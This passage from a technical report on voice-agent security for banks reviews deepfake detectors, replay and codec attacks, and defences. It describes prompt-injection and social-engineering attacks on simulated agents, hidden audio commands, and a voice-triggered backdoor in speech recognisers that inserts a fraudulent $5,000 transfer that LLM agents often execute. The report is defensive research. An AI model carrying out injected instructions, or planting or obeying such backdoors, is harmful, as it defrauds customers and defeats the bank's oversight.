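#### Whether compressed real speech should count as fake

Developers who put real speech through a neural codec for training have to label the result. Xiao and colleagues tried both labels. During training they replaced about half of the real clips with versions that had passed through one codec, and called those versions either real or fake. These are the EERs for the detector that combined XLS-R with AASIST:

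| Codec used in training | Real speech as recorded, labelled real | Real speech as recorded, labelled fake | Real speech after a codec, labelled real | Real speech after a codec, labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.67% | 10.67% | 22.06% | 22.06% |
| EnCodec | 10.97% | 12.43% | 14.96% | 27.43% |
| Mimi | 8.67% | 11.50% | 11.29% | 26.97% |
| DAC | 7.86% | 15.98% | 13.37% | 30.60% |
| XCodec2 | 12.68% | 11.25% | 21.73% | 21.33% |

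The first part of each column heading describes the real speech in the test, and the second gives the label used in training. For EnCodec, Mimi and DAC, labeling compressed speech as real sharply reduced the errors on it. Labeling it as fake increased those errors and, surprisingly, didn't improve overall detection of codec-based fakes.

Labelling the Mimi codec's output as real made fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi's decoder, harder to detect, raising the EER on them from 7.50% to 14.25%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the right label depends on whether a codec was designed mainly for compression or for synthesis. That rule would be hard to apply to calls, because a codec designed for synthesis can also transmit real speech.

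Labeling speech by who produced the words makes more sense for a bank. A customer who says "move 200 dollars to savings" is still the speaker, whichever codec carries the call. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) also takes this view and treats compression as never changing a clip's label.

Labelling real recordings as "fake" after passing them through a codec gives developers a practical source of training data. Many codec-based generators are closed, so developers can't easily collect enough of their speech, but anyone can pass real recordings through an open codec. Abdullah and colleagues tested seven detectors on fakes from codec-based generators in the CodecFake+ collection. The three trained with relabelled recordings had equal error rates (EERs) of 3.67% to 9.9%, while the four trained without them had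 EERs of 24.26% or more.

The same researchers then put real and synthetic clips through seven neural codecs. On the Fake-or-Real dataset, this raised the EER of one of the three detectors, XLS-R-2B, from 1.01% to an average of 51.2%. With conventional compression (MP3, AAC or Opus), the detector's EER was only 1.06% at 96 kilobits per second, an ordinary quality, but 35.67% at 12 kilobits per second.

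Abdullah and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that detectors trained on codec-processed speech are the most fragile. On In-the-Wild, XLS-R-2B ended at an equal error rate (EER) of 27.77%, close to the 25.43% of XLS-R-SLS, which had no such training. XLS-R-2B's error rose more mainly because it started much lower. Abdullah and colleagues also say that detectors often mistake compressed real speech for fake, but they report only EERs, which don't separate false alarms from misses.

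Their own detector, PCL-NET, learns from pairs of clips before and after compression. Training penalises differences between its internal descriptions of the two, so that it relies less on marks left by the codec:

training loss = classification loss + 0.7 × average difference within pairs

When trained with all seven codecs, PCL-NET had an average EER of about 13% on speech compressed with them, compared with 28.67% for the existing detectors. But on uncompressed clips from In-the-Wild, its EER was 18.04%, compared with 8.28% for a version trained without pairs. On the codec-based fakes in CodecFake+, its EER rose from 21.81% to 31.28%. It seems to have lost useful evidence by ignoring the marks that codecs leave.

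That trade-off may be avoidable. ASVspoof 5 counts real speech compressed with EnCodec as real, and ARCAS had an EER of 0.28% in that condition. ARCAS also did well on the fakes from codec-based generators in CodecFake+. A detector can evidently classify real speech compressed with one neural codec as real and still catch fakes generated using other codecs. This has not been tested with real speech compressed by a codec the detector was not trained on.

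### Replay

In a replay attack on a deepfake detector, someone plays a fake through a loudspeaker and records it again, or lets a phone's microphone pick it up. If x is the original sound, the new recording is

y(t) = Σₖ h(k)·x(t − k) + n(t)

where h(k) gives the strength with which the sound arrives after a delay of k samples, and n is noise. The values of h combine the effects of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. A clone with unnaturally clean silence after each word acquires an echo there, so a detector that looks for clean silence loses its clue.

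Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, replayed real and synthetic speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The equal error rate (EER) of their best detector, wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Nearly all the additional errors were synthetic clips accepted as real. The detector identified every original clip from the generator XTTS v2 as synthetic but only 59.4% of the replayed ones, while its accuracy on real speech fell only from 98.3% to 97.7%.

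When the researchers added noise to the original clips instead, accuracy on each generator changed by at most about 3 percentage points, so noise alone doesn't explain the drop. Training with the measured echoes helped more and cut the EER on replayed speech to about 11%. But those echoes came from the same rooms and equipment as the test, so this defender knew more about the replay conditions than a bank would.

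#### Replayed real speech

Müller and colleagues counted replayed real speech as real, while *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) counted it as an attack. Either choice can make sense. A meeting assistant should accept a recorded interview that someone plays to the room, but a bank that verifies customers by voice should reject a recording of a customer.

The EchoFake dataset contains speech from more than 13,000 people. A wav2vec 2.0 detector trained on it had an equal error rate of 0.27% with familiar speakers, generators and devices, but 11.86% when all three were new. In the harder test, it still caught 97% of replayed fakes. It did worst on replayed real speech, accepting about a third of it as live. Such speech has no traces of synthesis, so the detector has to pick up the effects of the loudspeaker and the room on the sound.

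#### ReplayFactor

*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two network branches, one for whether a person or a generator produced the speech and one for whether someone replayed it. The replay branch also receives measurements that respond to a loudspeaker's effect on high frequencies. Training teaches each branch to give similar representations to clips with the same answer, so replayed and unreplayed fakes become similar in the first branch and different in the second. The detector then classifies each clip as real, replayed real, fake or replayed fake.

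On EchoFake's harder test, ReplayFactor had an EER of 3.05%, compared with 7.26% for an ordinary four-class detector built on the same speech model. To test more devices, the researchers also recorded about 185,000 replayed fakes in Chinese, with 22 generators, nine loudspeakers and ten recording devices. The table shows how often two detectors trained on the same data put these clips in the right class:

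| Test condition | Ordinary detector | ReplayFactor |
|---|---|---|
| New generator | 93.97% | 96.95% |
| New devices | 82.59% | 83.00% |
| New generator and new devices | 73.30% | 73.75% |

New devices hurt detection more than new generators did, and ReplayFactor's design hardly helped with them. When both the device and the generator were new, it outperformed the ordinary detector by less than half a percentage point. Part of the reason may be that loudspeakers differ in how they weaken sound above 4,000 hertz, as He and colleagues found.

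The 73.75% may understate how often ReplayFactor detected replayed fakes, because labelling one as an ordinary fake would count as an error even though it would still warn a bank. The figure also covers only replayed fakes, so it doesn't measure false alarms on live speech. ReplayFactor did much worse when the researchers trained it on EchoFake and tested it on Müller and colleagues' recordings. Its F1 score on replayed fakes, which combines the share of these clips it found with the share of its replayed-fake labels that were right, was only 40%.

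### Deepfakes in real phone calls

A fraudster who plays a cloned voice into a phone combines replay with telephone compression. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, studied this at Microsoft with 80 volunteers who acted out honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre. The researchers used at least 16 types of phone and ten speech generators, and either fed the fakes directly into the call or played them through a loudspeaker.

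With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into calls and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. At those rates, a bank that received 99,900 genuine calls and 100 fakes would flag about 1,000 of the genuine calls. It would miss about 12 of the fakes if they were fed in directly, or about 24 if they were played through a loudspeaker. The test had only 1,143 segments of real speech, so about 11 of them determined the 1% threshold.

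The training data mattered more than the size of the detector. On the acted calls, adding about 70,000 clips that had been through real phone calls generally helped more than adding about 480,000 clips from public speech collections, many of them rebuilt with neural codecs and waveform generators. With all the training data, a detector with 3.55 million parameters caught 89.4% of the directly fed fakes, slightly more than the preferred detector, which has about 318 million parameters. The larger detector was clearly better only on fakes played through a loudspeaker.

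## Security controls that voice agents need beyond those for text agents

Even good detectors miss some attacks, so a bank needs controls that limit the damage when an attacker gets past the detectors. Some of these controls don't involve sound.

### Restricting what the agent can reach

In *Aegis*, Li and colleagues tested one such control, limiting the agent's access to customer records. They ran their simulated bank, help-desk and logistics agents on seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family. GPT-4o played the attacker in five roles, such as an impatient customer or a technical expert. It made ten attempts in each role, with up to ten exchanges per call.

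In one version of the test, the agents could read customer records directly. In the other, they could only send queries to software that held the records. The table gives the range of success rates across the seven models:

| Attacker's aim | Direct access to records | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass authentication | 9.2% to 18.0% | 0% |
| Extract private data | 13.6% to 27.8% | 0% |
| Gain extra privileges | 6.4% to 27.8% | 3.2% to 14.8% |
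| Plant false data or instructions | 3.6% to 18.8% | 7.2% to 15.2% |
| Waste the agent's resources | 36.8% to 71.8% | 44.8% to 71.2% |

The bank's agent identified callers by their phone number and the answer to a security question. A caller may be able to persuade an agent to reveal an answer it can read, but an agent that only submits the caller's answer for checking can't reveal the correct one. A criminal who had bought the correct answer would still pass the check. The agents didn't check voices, so the 0% result doesn't apply to cloned voices.

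The remaining failures vary in severity. An attack on resources succeeded if the agent told a joke or solved an unrelated maths problem, which wastes money but doesn't empty an account. In tests where callers sought extra privileges, they logged in with valid details and then asked for something like a higher credit limit, which the simulated tool could approve automatically. A real bank can enforce credit limits in its own software, however persuasive the caller is.

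Planting false data or instructions became slightly easier on all five OpenAI and Google models after the restriction. This may be due to chance, because the paper's design gives only 50 calls per model for each kind of attack. Three human callers bypassed authentication more often than GPT-4o did, with success rates of 13.6% to 22.0% when the agents had direct access, so tests with automated callers may underestimate this risk.

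Li and colleagues scored the attacks from transcripts, and none of them altered the audio, so a criminal could have typed them all into a chatbot. The study is good evidence for restricting any agent's access to data, but it doesn't test the controls that only voice agents need.

### What a text filter cannot see

A text filter checks words for malicious instructions, but a transcript normally omits who was speaking and to whom, and its words may differ from what was said.

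Before the agent acts, the bank therefore has to check separately whether the captured sound is genuine, who is speaking, whether the speech is live and whether the speaker was addressing the agent. It also has to check that the speech model recognized the words correctly. Recording customers raises a consent problem too, because a recording can identify them and help someone clone their voice.

#### Integrity of the captured sound

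The bank's app could run an ultrasonic injection detector on the phone, where the evidence is still intact. It could then add a digital signature, a code that lets the bank check whether anyone has altered the recording since the phone captured it.

Having the phone sign the audio it records would stop someone from editing the recording on its way to the bank. It wouldn't stop an attack that reaches the microphone, because the phone would also sign an ultrasonic command or a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. Signing also wouldn't work on an ordinary phone call, where codecs change the data and invalidate the signature.

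#### Speaker identity and authority

Besides verifying the caller's voice, the bank needs a rule about what that person may do. A customer's carer, for example, might be allowed to hear the balance but not send money. The bank's software should check the caller's permissions before every tool call, rather than leave the decision to the language model.

Good voice clones often pass the voice check, and a check at the start of the call doesn't cover someone who joins later. A bank could repeat the check before each transfer, but a two-second command contains little speech to compare.

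#### Live or synthetic speech

Besides running a deepfake detector, a bank can have its voice agent ask the caller to repeat a random phrase. This would stop a criminal who has only recordings of the customer, but not one with a speech generator that can produce the phrase on demand, and the detector would miss some of those calls. Customers who rely on a synthetic voice would need another way to prove who they are.

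#### The user's instructions and background sound

Text agents have a security advantage over voice agents. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE", with one typed and the other in an image. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often, although they almost always followed either one when it came alone.

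A defence based on this difference converts emails, web pages and other untrusted text into images before the model reads them, and leaves the user's request as text. In one test, the strongest attacks on GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 17.8% of the time when the untrusted text was converted to images, compared with 100% when it was left as text. Converting it to speech worked about as well.

Callers and attackers both give instructions to a bank's voice agent by sound, so the bank can't reserve a separate channel for callers. Training an agent to obey speech may also stop it from distinguishing a caller's instructions from an attacker's. Zhang and colleagues found that training models on harmless instructions in images made them more likely to follow instructions in images.

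The agent therefore has to separate voices within the sound, as CADV does, despite that defence's trouble with foreign-language instructions and busy meetings.

A developer can reduce the risk from uploaded recordings by disabling the agent's tools while it summarises the file. A hidden instruction could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent send an email during that step. The developer would also have to prevent any instruction in the summary from triggering a tool later.

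#### Integrity of the speech model

The previous controls depend on the speech model working as its developer intended. An attacker can undermine this by planting a backdoor during training, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) showed that a particular person's ordinary voice can be the trigger. The attacker has to tamper with the model once but needs no access to later calls.

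In one experiment, the tampered models added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to whatever the actor Judi Dench said. The speech recogniser Whisper-medium did this on 93.2% of new recordings of her and 1.7% of recordings of other people. The audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B did it on 77.4% and 3.3%, respectively.

The researchers then gave altered transcripts to agents with simulated banking tools. The table shows how often each agent made the transfer:

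| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

These rates cover only transcripts that already contained the false request. If those transcripts were typical, Whisper and Claude Opus together would make the transfer after about 77% of the target's utterances. GPT-4o's 57.3% is a rough average, because its results varied widely between three versions of the tampered recogniser. A more capable language model might do no better, since the false request looks like the customer's own.

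Another version of the backdoor added or removed the word "not", which could reverse an instruction such as "don't send the money". It worked on only 35% of suitable recordings. Success also depends on the target speaker and the channel. In a simpler test, Whisper replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of cases for Dench, but in between 50% and 68% for four other actors. Limiting Dench's speech to telephone frequencies reduced her rate to 53.2%, again with large differences between versions.

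A bank could send the same audio to a recogniser from an unrelated supplier and compare the transcripts, as MVP-EARS does. The comparison would expose an extra sentence about $5,000 but might miss a dropped "not". It could also fail if both suppliers had started from the same tampered model. Krčo and colleagues did not test this control. A digital signature on the model file would reveal tampering after release, but not a backdoor that was already in the file when the supplier signed it. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss the backdoor too, because few testers would sound like the target.

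Two other defences reduced the attack's success rate in tests, but neither worked in every case. Further training on clean speech cut the rate to 2.3% or less on Whisper. It was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where with one set of clean speech the rate fell only from 42% to 19% for one target and from 51% to 46% for another. Disguising callers' voices before recognition reduced the rate to 13% or less, but attackers who had prepared for this defence raised it to between 53% and 99%.

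#### Monitoring speech as it is spoken

A filter for a text agent can check a whole message before the model answers, but a full-duplex voice agent may start to answer, or prepare a tool call, while the customer is still speaking.

OpenAI's GPT-Live system card describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's replies during the conversation. When these checks find something that may be unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In more serious cases, it can end the call.

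OpenAI also built two sets of safety tests for voice. One uses recordings from people who agreed to share their conversations, and concentrates on cases the previous voice models had handled badly. The other uses difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech. GPT-Live generally matched or improved on the earlier models. The larger of two declines was in handling emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant.

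These tests measure whether the model replies safely, not whether a hidden sound can make it use a tool. OpenAI's testers also tried impersonation, scams and audio perturbations, but the system card gives no success rates for them. Because the testers worked without the live checks, such rates wouldn't have shown how well the complete product resists an attack. A bank can't tell from the card how GPT-Live would respond to an attack like AudioHijack.

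Interrupting the agent's speech also doesn't stop work that the backend has already started. For payments, the bank needs a monitor that can hold the tool call. The agent could keep talking while the bank's software waits for the customer to finish and the detectors to return their scores. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish between detecting that someone has stopped speaking and deciding that the evidence is strong enough to act on. The delay gives a detector more speech to examine, but it doesn't help against an attack the detector can't recognise.

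#### Consent for voice data and imitation

Customers can change a stolen password but not their voice. A bank could ask for separate permission to store a recording, to create a voice sample for verification and to use the recording for training. It would then have to delete the data when a customer withdraws permission.

OpenAI says it takes some of these steps with its test recordings, including checking that users agreed to share them, respecting later opt-outs and removing personal details. But deleting names and account numbers from a recording still leaves a recognisable voice. The microphone may also pick up family members or colleagues who have not consented.

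A voice-cloning company can ask the speaker to read a new consent statement aloud, then compare the recording with the sample to be cloned. This makes it harder to clone a stranger from an online video. But a criminal could use a clone from another generator to read the statement, or avoid the service and run an open generator. Consent checks therefore limit misuse of services that require them, but do little to protect a bank from fraud.

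### What AIUC-1 covers

Few banks can check all of this themselves, so some may look for certification to a standard such as AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes for AI agents. *AIUC-1 Explained*, from the security company Mindgard, reports that a January 2026 revision introduced voice-specific controls. A reported figure of more than 40 is unconfirmed, because neither Mindgard's explainer nor AIUC's own list of requirements gives a separate count of voice controls.

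That list accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. None of the 51 active requirements mentions voice, speech or audio. Several still apply to voice agents, including those to detect adversarial input, restrict unsafe tool calls, keep logs and tell people they are talking to an AI system.

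The standard's controls, which set out ways to meet each requirement, may include more specific measures. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory, and says that agents that generate speech are tested for voice-specific risks.

In AIUC's example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, the supporting evidence would include limits on tools and transactions and records of each tool call. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control that a company can choose whether to select, so a certificate doesn't assure a bank that a person will approve a large transfer.

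AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in the standard's success. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while outside auditors it accredits assess the controls. A Cloud Security Alliance announcement describes AIUC's business as certifying, auditing and insuring agents. AIUC advises banks not to let certificates replace their own judgement. It also argues that testing only the model can't show whether a product has suitable controls. That argument also applies to the GPT-Live system card.

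ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents and speech generators, also has a stake in the certificate. It was the first voice AI company to earn it, and it helps shape the voice-specific requirements. It tells customers that building on its platform meets up to 75% of the certification requirements. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, reports that the company's agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories but gives no failure rates. In ElevenLabs' announcement, AIUC's chief executive points to insurers' willingness to cover certified companies. That is weak evidence of security, because insurers can also protect themselves by charging more or excluding some claims.

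The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser expects vendors and buyers to need several rounds of audits to learn how much the certificate is worth. Until then, a bank could ask a certified supplier which audio attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded.

### A bank transfer under attack

Suppose a customer wants to move 200 dollars to savings, and an attacker wants the bank to send 500 dollars to an accomplice called Alex. The attacker has several ways to try this:

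| Attack | Transcript | Control that could catch it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden transmitter adds a command by ultrasound | The savings request, then "send 500 dollars to Alex" | Ultrasonic injection detector on the phone | Phones without a detector; signals with weak traces |
| Perturbed music plays near the phone | "Send 500 dollars to Alex", where a listener hears music | Second recogniser from another supplier | Small changes, such as a different amount |
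| A stranger's voice gives an instruction in the background | Both requests, with no sign of a second speaker | Voice separation | A clone of the customer's voice |
| A criminal calls with a cloned voice | An ordinary request to pay Alex | Deepfake detector | Clones that the detector misses |
| A criminal plays edited recordings of the customer | An ordinary request to pay Alex | A random phrase to repeat | A speech generator that can say the phrase |
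| A criminal uses their own voice and stolen security answers | An ordinary request to pay Alex | Speaker verification | Customers with no stored voice sample |
| The speech model contains a backdoor | The savings request, then a payment that nobody requested | Second recogniser from another supplier | A second model with the same backdoor |
| A fraudster persuades the real customer to pay | An ordinary request to pay Alex | Payment limits or a delay, since the voice is genuine | Payments below the limit |

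In half of these cases, the transcript contains only an ordinary request to pay Alex. In the others, a text filter might flag an unexpected second payment, but it couldn't determine whether the customer had asked for it.

Defending against every attack in the table would take at least five kinds of audio check: ultrasonic detection, a second recogniser, voice separation, deepfake detection and speaker verification. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). A bank with 99,900 genuine calls would have to handle about 4,900 false alarms.

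### Confirmation through a second channel

A simpler design would treat everything the agent hears as untrusted. The agent could prepare a transfer, but the bank's software would carry it out only after the customer approved it in the bank's app.

The app would have to take the amount and payee from the actual payment request, not from the agent's description of it. A customer who had asked to move 200 dollars to savings would then see "Send 500 dollars to Alex" and could refuse. The approval should cover only that payment. A spoken "yes" wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who can add a request to the call can probably add a "yes" too.

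This control could stop the first seven attacks in the table if the customer reads the screen and the attacker doesn't control the app. The bank wouldn't need to know whether the false request came from ultrasound, a clone or a backdoor, so the control is less vulnerable to new speech generators than a detector is. The agents in *Aegis* and in Krčo and colleagues' experiment could make transfers without such approval, so neither study measures how much it would help.

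Requiring approval for payments doesn't protect information, so a criminal with a cloned voice could still ask for the customer's balance or recent transactions. The bank could prevent this by making customers sign in through the app before the agent reveals anything. Neither control would stop hidden audio from making the agent give a genuine customer false information or a malicious link, because the customer would have signed in and there would be no payment to approve.

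An attacker can also target the second channel. A caller with a cloned voice might claim to have lost their phone and ask the bank to register a new one. If the bank agreed, the attacker could approve their own transfers. Changing a phone number or registering a device therefore needs at least as strong a check as sending money. Some callers really have lost their phones, and others don't use the app. Speaker verification and deepfake detection matter most for these customers if the bank identifies them by voice instead.

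Customers will also approve some payments by mistake. If they approved 5% of fraudulent requests (an invented figure), 100 calls with cloned voices would lead to five fraudulent payments. If a deepfake detector first caught 76 of those calls, customers would approve about one of the remaining 24, assuming that the calls the detector misses are no more likely than the others to fool them. The bank might accept the detector's false alarms for large payments to new recipients but not for every balance enquiry.

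Frequent approval requests could train people to tap "yes" without reading, so the bank might let small transfers through without asking for approval. It would then need a daily limit as well as a limit on each payment, or an attacker could send many small amounts. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the result of every action, correcting any mismatch and telling the user what happened. A bank could do this by notifying customers through its app and holding payments to new recipients long enough for customers to cancel them.

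If customers can approve transfers through a reliable second channel, the bank has little reason to buy ultrasonic detection or voice separation just to protect those transfers. It would still need to check its speech model, monitor what the agent tells customers and obtain consent for voice data, because payment approval does none of these things. Deepfake detection and speaker verification would mainly protect account recovery and large payments.

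Other voice agents have fewer alternatives to audio controls. A driver shouldn't have to read a screen to approve a request, and someone who asks a smart speaker to unlock the door may not have a phone nearby. Developers of these agents have to choose between forbidding risky actions and relying more heavily on audio controls that still miss attacks.

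## Testing detectors continuously across generators, accents and codecs

A bank that relies on a deepfake detector for account recovery and large payments needs to know how often the detector fails on the bank's own calls. It can't rely on last year's test for this, because customers buy new phones, networks switch codecs and new speech generators keep appearing. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that developers can never collect enough data to keep up.

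### Conditions multiply while data adds up

Their argument starts with a count. Speech reaches a detector from many devices, environments, codecs, accents and generators, in every combination. If each combination, or cell, needs n training clips, the total is

n × devices × environments × codecs × accents × generators × …

Suppose a bank distinguishes 10 kinds of phone, 5 environments, 6 codecs, 8 accents and 10 generators. That makes 24,000 combinations, which require 2.4 million clips at 100 clips each. One new codec adds another 4,000 combinations and 400,000 clips, but a month of recording yields about the same number of clips however many combinations there are. Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt".

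Some combinations of generator, accent and codec are also hard to test even with a large budget, because bank calls are private and some dialects have few recordings. Others don't exist until someone releases a new codec or generator, by which time the bank is already using the detector.

Gaps matter more because attackers can choose the combination of generator, accent and codec that the detector handles worst. If a detector missed 2% of fakes in 479 combinations and 90% in one, its average miss rate would be only 2.2%, but an attacker who found the weak combination would get through nine times out of ten.

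Speech recognisers work fairly well across the same variety of conditions. Berisha and colleagues attribute this to their reliance on the structure of speech, which persists across microphones and accents. Deepfake detectors instead rely on small remaining differences between real and synthetic speech, which vary with the generator, accent and codec and shrink as generators improve.

### Testing every generator against every kind of real speech

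Most tests pair fakes with one kind of real speech, often sentences read aloud in a quiet room. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, instead paired nine sets of real speech with fakes from 164 generators and calculated a separate EER for each of the 1,476 pairs. They did this for three detectors. These are the results for the strongest, Wav2Vec-SCL:

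| Real speech | Average EER | EER on the hardest generator |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences read aloud | 1% | 31% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 3% | 43% |
| Acted emotional speech | 4% | 57% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 7% | 73% |
| Social media | 8% | 65% |
| Audiobooks, noisier or accented | 10% | 69% |
| Interviews, first collection | 12% | 75% |
| Interviews, second collection | 12% | 72% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

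For every kind of real speech, at least one generator produced an EER above 30%, although the averages look tolerable. Kwok and colleagues recommend reporting the highest EER for each kind of real speech, since attackers will look for the generator that detectors handle worst.

Merging everything into one test would have hidden much of this. In one of the paper's examples, replacing one group of recordings with another moved the equal-error threshold from −3.78 to 1.95. With both groups in the test, the threshold was −3.67, so the second group barely affected it.

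#### The re-analysis by year and setting

Berisha and colleagues regrouped the Wav2Vec-SCL results by the setting of the real speech and the release year of the fakes. Errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. They conclude that newer generators have removed the traces that detectors relied on, and that meetings, interviews and social media are consistently the hardest settings.

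The conclusion about newer generators is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Each year refers to a collection's release, and a 2024 collection can include older generators. Six of the 35 sets of fakes from 2024 come from LlamaPartialSpoof, whose partly synthetic clips would be hard for a detector built to judge whole clips, regardless of the generator's age.

Recording quality may matter as much as whether people are conversing or reading. Noisier audiobook recordings had a higher average equal error rate (EER) than social media recordings. In meeting recordings with the same kind of conversation, moving from headsets to a distant microphone doubled the EER.

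Berisha and colleagues also point to the ASVspoof 2021 contest, where the leading system's error fell for 42 days while teams tuned their detectors. On day 43 the organisers added recordings with new attacks and codecs, and the error jumped above its starting level.

### Whether the gap is permanent

Berisha and colleagues call coverage debt "a permanent feature of the problem". Whether it is permanent depends on how much of what a detector learns in one cell carries over to others. If nothing carried over, every new codec would require thousands of new sets of recordings. If most of it did, a varied sample of cells might be enough.

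Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, found that with the same total of 40,000 synthetic clips, a detector trained on fakes derived from eight collections of real speech consistently beat one trained on fakes from a single collection. Spreading the clips over 16 generators also worked better than taking more clips from fewer generators.

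They then trained one detector design on different mixtures of data and tested it on ten collections. Eight of the ten had supplied none of the data for the two larger mixtures below:

| Training data | Average EER | EER on CFAD, a Chinese collection |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 alone | 12.06% | 21.01% |
| Twelve collections merged | 3.29% | 15.14% |
| The same data, sampled more evenly | 2.34% | 13.91% |

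This suggests that more data can narrow the gap. But the improvement on CFAD was much smaller than the average improvement, and an attacker who could choose the conditions would choose ones like CFAD's. The table therefore counts against Berisha and colleagues on the average case but supports them on the worst case.

Huang and colleagues also report that error falls as a power law in the number of generators or sources. They measure error as the harmonic mean of the EER and the error rate at a fixed threshold, which stays close to the smaller of the two. A detector with an EER of 2% that got half its decisions wrong at the fixed threshold would score only 3.8%. The law is therefore a poor guide to how a deployed detector will improve.

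Other results suggest the gap can narrow. Teffic-Audio had EERs of about 2% or less on four collections it was not trained on. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on English and Chinese and measured EERs of 3.91% to 5.65% on five other languages.

Selvarajan and colleagues report that the leading detector's error rate on Podonos' test fell from 1.95% in May 2026 to 0.07% in October. This drop is weaker evidence because the clips appear to have stayed the same while detectors improved. Vendors now run their own detectors on the clips and submit the answers. Since October, each vendor has also seen its score before deciding whether to publish it.

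Berisha and colleagues also argue that the detection problem is permanent because synthetic and real speech will increasingly overlap as generators improve and phone lines degrade real speech. Even a detector with perfect training data would then make some errors. That is probably right, but they don't estimate how many. An unavoidable error rate of 0.1% would be a nuisance for a bank, while one of 10% would make the detector nearly useless.

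Multiplying generators by accents and codecs gives a fair count of what a bank might have to test, but it overstates what a detector has to learn. New generators will keep creating gaps, and this evidence doesn't establish how large each gap will be or how long it will last. Berisha and colleagues advise using detectors to trigger further checks rather than as the only barrier to a payment, and that advice holds regardless of the size or duration of the gaps.

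### Why the equal error rate flatters a deployed detector

Each equal error rate (EER) has its own threshold, chosen after the test, so Kwok and colleagues' method uses up to 1,476 thresholds for each detector, but a bank using a detector has to keep the single threshold it set beforehand.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured the difference this makes. They took a public detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST, set its threshold on part of ASVspoof 2019 and kept that threshold for two other collections:

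| Test material | EER | False alarm rate at the old threshold | Miss rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, part of the deepfake set | 7.92% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The detector's EER was 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019 and 11% on In-the-Wild. At the threshold set on ASVspoof 2019, which is the one a bank would have had, it would have flagged nearly four out of five real speakers in In-the-Wild. The 11% EER alone would suggest a mediocre detector that a bank might still use for a first check. These figures are for one detector with old training data, and better-trained ones may shift much less.

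#### Correcting the threshold without labels

A bank could try to correct the scores using its own calls, without knowing which are fake. Zhou and Wang tested seven such methods. Three of them, including one that rescales all scores to a standard average and spread, can't change the EER because they apply an increasing function to the scores. The clips stay in the same order, so the available trade-offs between false alarms and misses stay the same. These three methods can only help by moving scores relative to the threshold.

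One of the three methods did help on In-the-Wild. It labels the top quarter of scores as real and the bottom quarter as fake, then uses those labels to set the threshold. False alarms fell from 78.7% to 47.3%, while misses rose only to 1.5%. On the ASVspoof 2021 clips, 96% of which were fake, the same method accepted every fake.

A bank has the opposite mix. Nearly all its calls are real, so the lowest-scoring quarter, which the method treats as fake, would come almost entirely from honest customers. Zhou and Wang recommend testing any such correction on at least two different mixes of real and fake speech. A bank could set a threshold more safely from a small set of its own calls already known to be real or fake.

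#### Speech DF Arena

The pooled EER on the Speech DF Arena leaderboard addresses part of this problem by applying one threshold to all 14 collections. It can also rank detectors differently from average EER. In Dowerah and colleagues' results, XLSR-Mamba ranked second among 12 open detectors on average EER (14.21%) but fifth on pooled EER (20.12%).

Five of the 12 detectors had a lower pooled EER than average EER, probably because large collections count for more in the pool. Researchers still choose the pooled threshold after seeing the answers, so it is more favourable than a threshold set in advance.

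Modulate's detector led the leaderboard in August with an average EER of 1.104%, but Modulate (2026) lists several gaps in the leaderboard's coverage. The leaderboard tests detectors on complete files rather than live audio, most of its collections have more bandwidth than a phone line, and none includes languages other than English and Mandarin. Its recordings also contain no hold music or recorded menus, which a bank's detector would process every day. Modulate advises customers to set the threshold on their own labelled recordings.

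### A test for one bank

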